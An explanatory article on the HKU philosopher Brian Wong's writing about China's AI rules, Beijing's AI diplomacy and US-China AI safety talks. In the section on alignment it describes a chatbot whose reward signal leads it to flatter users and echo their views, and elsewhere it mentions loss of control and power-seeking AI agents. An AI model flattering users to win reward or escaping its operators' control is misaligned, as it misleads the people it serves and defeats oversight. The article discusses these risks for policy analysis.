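# Brian Wong on China's AI governance and Beijing's view of AI risk

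## Who is Brian Wong, and what has he written about AI in China?

Brian Wong is a political philosopher at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) who explains Chinese politics and foreign policy to English-language readers. Since 2023 he has also written about how China and the United States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), where they might cooperate, and how much room that leaves for other countries. China has binding rules for AI services and is active in diplomacy over how the world should govern AI. Outside observers disagree about how much its leaders worry about the gravest dangers, such as humans losing control of AI systems. Wong offers one interpretation of those leaders' views, though his work on AI is limited to a handful of articles, a short co-written book, and some talks and interviews.

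Wong signs his newspaper columns Brian Y. S. Wong. He is a different person from the former Alibaba executive Brian Wong, from Audrye Wong, a critic of Beijing's AI diplomacy, and from Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI.

### From political philosophy to AI

Wong described his background in May 2026 on a Carnegie Council ethics podcast, *Practicar la empatía estratégica y gestionar valores contrapuestos* (2026). The conversation is in English, but the title comes from the Spanish edition of the site. He was born in Hong Kong, grew up speaking English and Cantonese, and began learning Mandarin at two. As a young man he taught English and coached debaters on the mainland. He then spent eight years at Oxford, finishing with a doctorate in politics.

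Wong has long studied authoritarian rule and historical injustice, above all colonialism. In *Moral Debt*, his book on historical injustice, he argues that the heirs of wrongdoers inherit an obligation to the heirs of the victims. His doctorate dealt with the responsibilities of citizens who live under authoritarian rule.

According to his profile on the website of INSEAD, a business school, Brian Wong is an assistant professor of philosophy at HKU and a fellow of its Centre on Contemporary China and the World. He also advises a programme on ethics, AI and society at the university's Institute of Data Science. Outside HKU, he is an honorary fellow of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a strategy adviser to the Oxford Global Society, a think tank. He also writes a column for the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*.

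Wong came to AI late, through philosophy and his work on geopolitics, as he explained on *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt*, a 2026 podcast from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Philosophy led him to study cheap data-labelling work in poorer countries, which he connects to colonial exploitation, and how AI can both strengthen authoritarian governments and cause problems for them. He added that he does not regard authoritarianism as uniformly bad, and admitted that this view is controversial. His work on geopolitics got him interested in what small and medium-sized states can still decide for themselves when two giants dominate a technology.

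So he approaches AI as a student of power and responsibility. He is neither a computer scientist nor a lawyer, and in the CIGI conversation he deferred on legal regulation to his co-author Boris Babic, an HKU colleague trained in law, philosophy and statistics. That matters for anyone using Wong as a guide to China's AI rules, which are legal texts with a good deal of technical detail.

### His writing on AI, by date

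- September 2023, China-US Focus: Wong, *If the U.S. and China Can’t Work Together on AI Regulation* (2023), on the cost to the world if the two countries fail to cooperate.
- February 2024, China-US Focus: a second article on AI for the same site.
- May 2025, *South China Morning Post*: Wong, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025), against the picture of AI as a contest between two countries.
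- January 2026, *Fortune*: Babic and Wong, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), an essay drawn from their book.
- 2026, Cambridge University Press: *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, the short book with Babic.
- April 2026, *South China Morning Post*: Wong, *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* (2026), a case for the city as a centre of AI governance, here under the title a blog gave its repost.
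- 5 June 2026, China-US Focus: Wong, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), his most direct treatment of the worst risks.
- 8 June 2026, *South China Morning Post*: Wong, *As AI upends humanity, we must focus on what makes us human* (2026), a defence of the humanities.
- September 2026, *Fortune*: Wong, Babic and Ilovski, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026), on Southeast Asia's options.

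The book's exact publication date is unclear. The two authors launched it at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand on 25 February, according to the club's notice, *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2026). The CIGI hosts introduced it as recently published, but Wong still called it "upcoming" in his June article on extinction.

Wong also gave a talk on the book at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. HDFF's written account, *Book Talk by Dr. Brian Wong, Faculty of Political Science, Chulalongkorn University*, paraphrases him, so it is better evidence of his themes than of his wording.

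Nearly all of this writing concerns relations between states, with China's domestic AI rules as a side topic. AI is also a minor subject in Wong's wider journalism. His author page at China-US Focus, *Brian Wong*, shows ten articles between 7 January and 5 June 2026, only one of which is about AI. The other nine cover subjects such as Myanmar's election, the strikes on Iran, and China's agreement with the European Union on electric-car prices.

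His articles for *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, are mainly about Chinese and Hong Kong politics. His author page there lists twelve articles from October 2019 to November 2020. Seven are about Hong Kong, four about Chinese diplomacy or nationalism, and one about Malaysia.

### How he reads Chinese politics

Wong calls his approach "strategic empathy". He told the Carnegie Council that the aim is to see the world as other people see it, well enough to know what they care about and in what order. He thinks this is necessary to negotiate with them, find a compromise or learn from them. He calls the empathy "strategic" because too much of it is a burden and can weaken a person's own commitments, so one should see just enough of the other side's view and keep one's own. He distinguishes this from relativism and from the habit of changing one's opinions to suit whoever one is with.

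His two further rules are to admit ignorance and to pay attention to language and context, because an ordinary Chinese phrase can sound alarming in literal translation. He gave the example of an idiom that literally translates as exhausting one's tendons and draining one's energy, but just means that someone is worn out.

Wong applies the method to China's leaders. He thinks they care first about keeping the Communist Party in power. He insists that living standards, the environment and the fight against corruption are real motives for them, but as ways of holding on to power. In his view, they use values as shortcuts for decisions and as useful rhetoric. In foreign policy, he thinks they have learned from repeated deals to leave the other side 30 or 40 percent of the gains, because otherwise it will refuse the deal and they will lose the remaining 60 or 70. He also thinks Chinese official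 statements are often ambiguous on purpose, which lets leaders settle on one option later and deny that they ever meant another.

Wong did not apply that last point to AI in the interview, but if he is right, a Chinese declaration about AI safety is decent evidence of what the leadership finds useful to have on record, and much weaker evidence of what it believes or will do. Budgets, enforcement and institutions would be better evidence of those. His theory is also hard to test. A reader who expects deliberate ambiguity can fit almost any statement into it, vague or precise, and Wong offered no internal documents or named officials that would let a listener check his account of the leaders' reasoning.

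He also tends to ask whom people mean by "China". He told the Carnegie Council that one must distinguish the Chinese people from the Chinese government, and that any discussion of the government has to include the Party. He warned against treating a regime's interests as the people's. He sees ministries within the state as competing with one another. When someone speaks of the government's plan for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, he wants to know which department's plan it is, or even which director's.

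According to HDFF, Wong argued at Chulalongkorn University that talking about "China" or "the US" as a single actor hides the differing agendas of companies, regulators and armed forces.

This is a sensible corrective to a lot of commentary, but Wong doesn't always follow it himself. In his article on extinction, he addresses his proposals to "both governments" and "both powers" and says little about which agencies would carry them out. Babic and Wong describe AI competition as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if each player trusts the others to do so. Here too, the US and China are single players who can each make a choice and keep to it. If the ministries on one side are fighting over who decides, trust is harder to establish than the game implies. The simplification is defensible, since heads of government do sign agreements on behalf of whole countries,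 but it means Wong's policy proposals rest on an assumption he rejects in his political analysis.

### His clients, his city and his publisher

Wong advises businesses. The INSEAD profile mentions briefings for multinationals, hedge funds, family offices and investors on risks in the Global South, and Wong said unprompted on the CIGI podcast that he helps multinationals, hedge funds and banks understand Chinese foreign policy. Such clients pay for a view of where policy is heading, which may be one reason his commentary dwells on leaders' interests and room for bargaining. This work also gives him a professional stake in being able to interpret Beijing, though nothing in his AI writing shows that a client influenced it.

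Wong lives and works in Hong Kong, where a national security law in force since 2020 gives scholars reason to choose their words carefully on some subjects. He still says things that no official spokesman would. He told the Carnegie Council that the Party puts its own survival first and that, as of April 2026, he saw little willingness in China to supply global public goods such as security. The Bangkok talk covered the use of AI to track dissent, automate censorship and predict unrest.

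The April 2026 column shows a more ordinary professional interest. Wong urges the city to fund scholarships for young scholars interested in AI, asks its Research Grants Council to support work on the technology's effects, and praises a conference held at his own university. His proposals may be good ideas, but they would also benefit people in his position. In a disclosure in the September *Fortune* article, Wong and colleagues thank HKU's data science institute for research funding.

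Three of the nine items listed above appeared on the website China-US Focus. Its publisher, the China-United States Exchange Foundation, is a Hong Kong organisation that Tung Chee-hwa, the city's first chief executive after the 1997 handover, set up in 2008 to promote ties between the two countries. A site with that purpose is likely to publish more arguments for cooperation than other outlets do. But Wong makes much the same case in *Fortune*, an American business magazine, so the outlet doesn't explain his view.

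None of this refutes anything he writes. His claims about Chinese rules and intentions have to be judged by Chinese texts and by what Chinese institutions do.

### The terms he uses, and the regulator behind the rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Wong and colleagues apply the term to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Because the most capable models change, a rule for frontier models will cover different systems from one year to the next. Frontier risk is the severe harm such models could cause. It includes large-scale misuse, such as a militant group using an AI agent to attack a power grid, and loss of human control, in which a system pursues something its operators do not want and cannot stop.

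Alignment means making an AI system act as the people it serves intend or would endorse. In the extinction article, Wong uses the example of a chatbot meant to make its user happier. A device measures signs of happiness, and each positive reading reinforces whatever the chatbot has just produced. Over time the chatbot starts to flatter the user, or to show only opinions the user already likes. This is what its training rewarded, but it may still be bad for the user. Wong asks why, and suggests that it may be the wrong kind of happiness, or that happiness based on falsehoods may not last. He argues that people have to decide what a system should be aligned with (preferences, interests, something else) before they can say whether it is aligned. He calls the failure "non-alignment".

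An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, so a catastrophe that leaves survivors could still qualify. Wong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. That figure is one expert's judgement, as there is no data from which to calculate it.

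Wong moves quickly from the flattering chatbot to the far larger danger of extinction. He points to current uses of advanced AI, including autonomous weapons, the planning of attacks on transport systems, and mass-market assistants. His thought seems to be that a small mismatch between a system's goal and what people intended becomes dangerous once the system has enough power over the world. That argument is reasonable, but it also depends on people handing over such power and being unable to take it back, which he mostly takes for granted.

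The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads the drafting of China's binding AI rules. These include the Interim Measures, which have applied since August 2023 to generative AI services offered to the public. Wong told the Carnegie Council that the CAC had been "butting heads" over AI governance with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, and that the NDRC had clearly won. He cited no document or decision to support this. The NDRC could have won control of overall AI strategy while the CAC stayed in charge of the rules companies have to follow.

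## How does Wong read China's rules on algorithms and generative AI?

Wong discusses China's AI rules mainly in a few sentences of his September 2023 article on cooperation with the United States. He wrote that Beijing had introduced "some of the most sweeping regulations concerning generative AI", meaning the Interim Measures, which had taken effect a month earlier. He thought their drafters had adjusted them to suit the AI industry. He also took them as a clear sign that the central government worried about what AI services could do to the public and wanted to act early.

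Wong suggested that the United States could learn from the "expansive and outcome-oriented nature" of Chinese regulation, and that China could learn from the way American technology companies, legislators and technical advisers debate policy with one another. He faulted both countries for ignoring harm that crosses borders.

Wong's description of China's rules as "sweeping" was fair at the time. He compared them with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was not binding, and the European Union (EU) had not yet passed its AI Act. But Wong says little in his article about what the Chinese rules contain, and his other claims depend on their content.

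### What the rules require

China has regulated AI one type of service at a time, reusing parts of each measure in the next. The first rules, which took effect in March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which posts, videos or products a user sees. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced them to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps used algorithms to select what people read.

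Much of the text is about content. Platforms have to promote mainstream values and manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. After a public outcry over delivery riders, officials added protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They also restricted price discrimination and addictive designs, and gave users the right to switch recommendations off and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

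The same rules created the algorithm registry. Developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security self-assessment and tell the government how they trained the algorithms and on which datasets. The government publishes a limited version of each filing.

The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, cover text, voice, images and video that an algorithm generates or alters. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term for deepfakes. Regulators finished the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must label content that might mislead people, register users under their real names and file with the registry. The content must "adhere to the correct political direction".

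Their response to ChatGPT was the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies signed. The measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A company or university that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public falls outside them. Providers have these main duties:

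- In training, they have to use lawfully sourced data and base models, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They also have to take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate and diverse.
- Their services have to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The measures forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Providers also have to work against discrimination.
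- Before launch, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing.
- Once the service is running, providers bear legal responsibility as producers of online content. When they find illegal output they have to stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

Penalties come mainly from older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that an amended Cybersecurity Law with higher penalties came into force in January 2026.

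### From labels to AI companions

Regulators have expanded the rules considerably since Wong's article. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the rules on labelling AI-generated content that they adopted in March 2025. From September 2025, service providers had to attach a visible label and another in the file's metadata.

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026) goes through them article by article in *Love, Simulated*. Providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their relationships with real people. They must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user is about to harm themselves. They may not offer minors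 virtual partners. New services need a security assessment, as do existing ones that pass a million registered users.

Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao app on 30 June 2026, and Alibaba closed its own on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their data to a sister app. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (roughly €25,000), so fines alone can hardly explain why the big platforms pulled back. Regulators can also suspend a service and summon a company's legal representatives, which large platforms probably fear more.

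Enforcement of the older rules has also increased. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the increase to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps the CAC punished over labels.

China still has no single national AI law. On 3 November 2026 an official of the NDRC, the planning agency, promised to speed one up, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC's role in the announcement partly fits Wong's claim that it has beaten the CAC in their contest over AI governance. Singer and Sheehan also describe the NDRC's rise, noting that it signed the Interim Measures second, ahead of five other agencies. But they say the CAC kept control of content rules, the rules AI companies most often have to deal with.

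### Sweeping in 2023, "regulation-light" in 2025

In May 2025 Wong praised an EU plan as an alternative to the "regulation-light American and Chinese approaches". He used the phrase in passing, in an article about other countries' influence over AI, and didn't explain it. It looks like a reversal but may not be one, because broad rules can still require little of companies, and he had already written in 2023 that the drafters took business interests into account.

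Angela Zhang, then a law professor at HKU, made the most developed argument for this reading of China's rules in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that the Chinese state has little reason to be strict with AI companies because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports and the economic slump of 2023 further weakened the case for strictness.

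In her view, the Interim Measures matter mostly as a signal. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for direction, so when drafters soften a text, enforcers and investors learn that the leadership wants growth. Her main evidence is the difference between the CAC's April 2023 draft and the final version three months later.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text, July 2023 |
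|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Correcting a model that produces illegal content | Within three months | No deadline |
| Profiling users | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Users who misuse the service | Provider must suspend or end service | Provider may warn them or limit functions instead |
| What counts as misuse | Includes breaches of commercial and social ethics | Illegal activity only |

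The final text also made explicit that the measures apply only to services for the public. Zhang calls the result a "bifurcated approach" that combines strict control of information with lenient rules for industry. If she is right, Wong's two descriptions are compatible. But she thinks the measures offer the public "little protective value", whereas Wong saw real concern about risk.

I would not take "light" too far, even for 2025.

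Launching a public chatbot would still have been burdensome for a start-up. Singer and Sheehan confirm that regulators softened the draft, but call the technical standards that followed "still highly burdensome". Zhang herself describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had, and cites lawyers who found it stricter than the usual assessment for online services.

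The contrast with Europe has also weakened since then. Roeingh, a German legal trainee on placement at the European Commission's AI Office, compared how the two systems treat AI companions and found that Europe fell short of the Chinese standard on several key points. The Commission proposed its own rules in September 2026, two months after China's took effect.

Singer and Sheehan argue that the shift occurred because China's leaders loosen the rules when they feel behind in technology and tighten them when they feel strong. On that theory, Wong's phrase fits the looser period after ChatGPT, which was ending as he wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in early 2025 that matched the best American ones, though a weak economy still gave leaders a reason not to tighten the rules.

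The softening of the draft also complicates what Wong said each country could learn. The draft was outcome-oriented because it made providers answerable for whether output was true. The final text mostly requires providers to make an effort. Regulators do still test results on political content. Singer and Sheehan report that CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on how often the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

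Beijing had just been through a good deal of consultation. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to the draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text reflected many of the experts' suggestions. Wong's article doesn't mention this process. He could reply that the American one is more open, which is true at least of the lobbying.

### The duty to uphold official ideology

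The bigger omission in the 2023 article is the duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values. The Interim Measures require a security assessment only for services with the power to sway opinion or mobilise people. Under these measures, a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice but lacked that power could launch without an assessment. The measures also deal with harms like fraud, bias and bad advice, and someone who knew them only from Wong would probably take the risks to the public to be harms of this kind.

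Wang argues that information control is a "core design requirement" of China's approach to AI. Developers, she writes, have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model produces. She cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, evaded them or gave the official line. Controls can also remain in exported models. One study she cites found that a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Chinese law doesn't require models to soften criticism of Uganda's government, so some of the slant may be a side effect of training.

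This evidence makes the omission serious, but it doesn't show that concern for the public is a pretence. Sheehan calls information control "a central goal" of the first three sets of rules, but still finds substantial protections for workers and consumers in them. The 2026 measures on AI companions prohibit content that endangers state security, as Chinese internet rules generally do, but most of their detailed provisions deal with dependence, self-harm and children. Roeingh reports that observers think worry about the falling birth rate also motivated them. Wong's account of official motives fits these measures better than the ones he was writing about.

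Wong discussed AI-aided censorship and surveillance in his Bangkok talk, but only as tools of authoritarian governments in general. According to HDFF, he also warned against treating China as a simple case of state control, because its regulators do not always enforce rules uniformly or in coordination.

There is good evidence for that. Singer and Sheehan judge many provisions of the early rules too vague to enforce, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy". Roeingh found that ByteDance's companion app still treated age checks as optional, and that minors get around identity checks by using someone else's ID. But uneven enforcement does little to reassure developers, who have to guess which political answers will cause trouble. It may well lead companies to censor more than the rules require.

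### Does the type of government matter?

Wong's broader answer to this kind of criticism is that people make too much of the difference between democracies and authoritarian states, a habit he called a "regime type fixation" on the CIGI podcast. Americans, he said, can vote for their representatives but not for the companies that build AI, and lobbyists influence the people meant to regulate those companies. He added that users can in theory refuse to let companies spy on them, but they would lose too much by giving up the services. He concluded that someone in a nominally democratic country may have no more influence over AI and its safeguards than someone in a non-democratic one.

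This argument is persuasive as a complaint about corporate power, and it identifies a problem that elections don't solve by themselves. It works less well as a comparison. Zhang notes that American AI companies face lawsuits and pressure to pay media companies for training data, while Chinese courts lack independence and the Party oversees them closely. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. The Interim Measures give people in China the right to complain to regulators about an AI service, but the same regulators enforce the political content rules.

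The 2023 consultation shows the extent of outside influence on China's rules. Scholars and companies helped remove the three-month deadline and the guarantee of accurate output, but the April draft's duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values stayed in the final text.

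## What does Wong make of Beijing's AI diplomacy, and what does he think it could agree with Washington?

Wong has written far more about what China and the United States might agree on than about what China has already proposed internationally. China's main proposal is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Wong mentions it only in passing. In *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement*, Wong (2024) wants academics to advise regulators, especially at the CAC, which he says "helmed" the Initiative, but he doesn't discuss its contents.

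### What China has proposed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes eleven non-binding recommendations. Countries that supply AI products abroad should respect the buying country's sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". All countries, whatever their size or political system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative does not name a country responsible for these, but Washington had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before Xi announced it.

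The text mentions human control in only part of one sentence, which says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same paragraph recommends testing systems according to their level of risk. China also asks countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but this wording doesn't commit them to any action.

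In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai that expanded these principles into a programme of work, from computing infrastructure and open-source models to safety testing. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, the same month Xi spoke about AI in Shanghai. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the organization began with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, and China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate.

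Wong is partly right to credit the CAC with the Initiative. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the CAC published it on 18 October 2023. Two weeks later a CAC director, Gao Lin, suggested ways to promote it, such as using it as a framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. But Xi announced the Initiative, and the Foreign Ministry presented it to the press the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's UN ambassador then sent it to the Secretary-General. The CAC clearly had a large part in publishing and promoting the Initiative, but these records don't show who drafted it, so they don't fully support Wong's word "helmed".

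### What Wong would put on the table

In September 2023, Wong proposed a joint AI safety committee of senior officials, academics and company representatives. It would meet often, online and on neutral ground, to share findings about how AI systems behave and look for rules both countries could accept. It would also set limits on the data and methods each side uses to train its models.

The last task is unusual. China restricts access to much of its data, and leading American AI companies exclude users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Wong fears that Chinese and American models trained on such different data will produce hostile judgements about the other country. In 2024 he added that their output might exaggerate risks or oversimplify the costs of a conflict.

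The worry is reasonable, though he cites no model that has developed such a bias. Limits on data seem a poor remedy, because companies guard their training data and neither government could easily check the other's compliance. Officials would also have to agree on what counts as prejudice, while China's rules forbid output that harms the nation's image. It would probably be easier to test finished models from both countries on the same crisis scenarios and compare their answers.

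In the 2023 article, Wong also asks both governments to keep some research open to foreign funding and to renew their 44-year-old science agreement. He distinguishes "technical research", such as chip design, from "management research" on governance and regulation, which he thinks involves few secrets. He also wants the two countries to work with others on using AI for disaster planning and farming.

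By February 2024 Wong was more careful about which topics to leave out. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI three months earlier, and Wong wanted experts and companies to hold Track 2 talks alongside them. He set aside semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, algorithms that reflect military strategy and tactics, and AI in intelligence and counterintelligence. He thought the two countries could still agree that human commanders, not AI systems, should make battlefield decisions.

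This list is realistic about Washington but fits less well with what Beijing wants. The Initiative objects to technological barriers, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. If a negotiation leaves chips out, China has much less reason to make concessions elsewhere.

In June 2026 Wong made three proposals, and the limits on training data were gone:

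- A joint Track 1.5 committee would write and keep updating tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans in AI agents. Scientists would also have safe channels for sharing "red flags", particularly about closed models.
- The two governments would track and counter AI agents that malicious non-state groups develop or spread. Wong also worries about rogue states that might use such an agent for extortion.
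- Universities and research institutes in the two countries would work together more openly, partly to agree on how to describe existential risks to the public.

Common tests are a better idea than limits on training data, since each side could run them on its own models without handing over the data. The reporting channels would be harder to set up, because a company that reports a dangerous flaw in its model may also reveal to a rival what the model can do. Wong doesn't explain what would make a channel safe enough for such reports.

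Both governments have an obvious interest in stopping a third party from attacking a power grid. But tracking the attackers would probably involve the intelligence agencies whose use of AI Wong placed off limits in 2024.

### From "guardrails" to an incident channel

After his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump said the two had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Wong thought this paved the way for more substantive cooperation between ministries. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the two sides agreed at the summit to hold new AI safety talks, which former American officials saw as a chance to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. But Stan (2026) pointed out in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the leaders had signed nothing.

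The pace then picked up:

- On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. (Officials had in fact met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.
- On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is this administration's term for AI in general.
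- On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports.
- On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.
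- On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account is in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Wong's ideas have held up fairly well. The military understanding is close to what he thought possible in 2024, although "involved" could describe an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's summary of the September talks, Xi offered to work jointly to prevent the misuse of AI. This resembles Wong's second proposal from June.

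Wong's idea of shared tests also resembles a proposal from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it listed a common grading of AI risks first among the subjects for the November dialogue between China and the US. It argued that the two countries have to agree on what counts as a major risk, or as a serious loss of control, before they can coordinate on anything harder.

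None of this is evidence that either government listened to Wong. Incident reporting was already a common idea by then, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for versions of it that September.

The governments have also settled very little in public. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 wanted reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. On 24 November Caixin still described the dialogue as set for that month, and it is unclear whether it took place on time. Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global AI rules.

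### A stag hunt or a race?

Wong's case for these talks rests on an argument he shares with Babic, that countries are wrong to think of AI as a race. On the CIGI podcast, Babic said that everyone in the space race knew what counted as winning, but that there is no such agreement about AI. He also said that AI has no secrets to guard like those of nuclear weapons, because the underlying mathematics is well known, and that shutting foreigners out can hurt the country that does it. His example was NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had said it would refuse papers from institutions on an American restricted list. Babic thought this meant rejecting knowledge that the United States should want.

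Babic and Wong prefer the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone. In one, everyone hunts the stag, and in the other, everyone settles for a rabbit. In AI, the stag represents both the commercial gain from cooperation and the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation caused by one side overestimating the other.

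An example with invented numbers shows how the game works. Each entry is what one country gets, depending on what the other does.

| | The other cooperates | The other goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | 4 | 0 |
| Go alone (rabbit) | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be a country's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average and going alone is always worth 2, so cooperating is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In this game, even a modest incident channel could lead a purely selfish government to cooperate, for example by raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6.

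The result changes if a country that goes alone while the other cooperates gets 5, because it gains a lasting lead. Going alone is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every level of trust. Even a country certain that the other will cooperate does better by going alone, since it would get 5 instead of 4. Both countries therefore go alone and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. The countries would need a way to detect cheating and penalize it.

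So the argument depends on how much a lone leader would gain. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says Washington's strategy assumes that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence wins a permanent advantage, a picture he thinks is incomplete. Wong himself reported that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should "secure a competitive edge in AI". If leaders on both sides believe that a lead is worth that much, they are not playing a stag hunt, whatever the true payoffs are.

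Wong's best reply, in the same 2025 article, is to ask what the winner would lose if unrestrained development led to a loss of human control. In the example, suppose that racing ahead brings a prize of 5 but also some chance of a disaster worth 0. Once that chance exceeds one in five, the expected prize falls below the 4 from mutual cooperation, and cooperation is stable again. If the disaster were much worse than 0, a smaller chance would be enough. Fear of losing control is therefore central to his case, because it is what would persuade a leading country to hold back.

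Babic and Wong's own argument for the stag hunt is less convincing. Their example of a race is a scene from *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Game theorists call that game chicken, and it isn't a race to a prize. They also derive the stag hunt from the fact that a model's owner can exclude people from it, but one person's use doesn't use it up. A stag hunt is a pattern of payoffs, and these properties don't produce that pattern. A company can share a model freely and still profit from having had it first. Babic's point about secrets is also hard to reconcile with Wong's June article, in which he complains of the "veils of secrecy" around closed models.

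### Middle powers and Hong Kong

Wong also thinks focusing on China and the United States leaves out too many other countries. Malaysia has 13 percent of the world market for packaging, assembling and testing chips, according to his 2025 article, and advanced chips have reached China through Southeast Asian states. On the CIGI podcast he praised Kenya for adapting existing foreign models to Swahili, farming and health care instead of competing to build the largest ones.

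He recommends that these states agree temporarily on particular issues, which he calls "alignment". He doesn't expect them to form a bloc, and he has little hope for a declaration signed by almost 200 countries. His approach is sensible, but it limits what middle powers can do about frontier risk. Malaysia can bargain over chip packaging, but it has much less say over whether an American or Chinese company tests a model properly before release. Babic conceded on the podcast that such countries also have trouble coordinating with one another.

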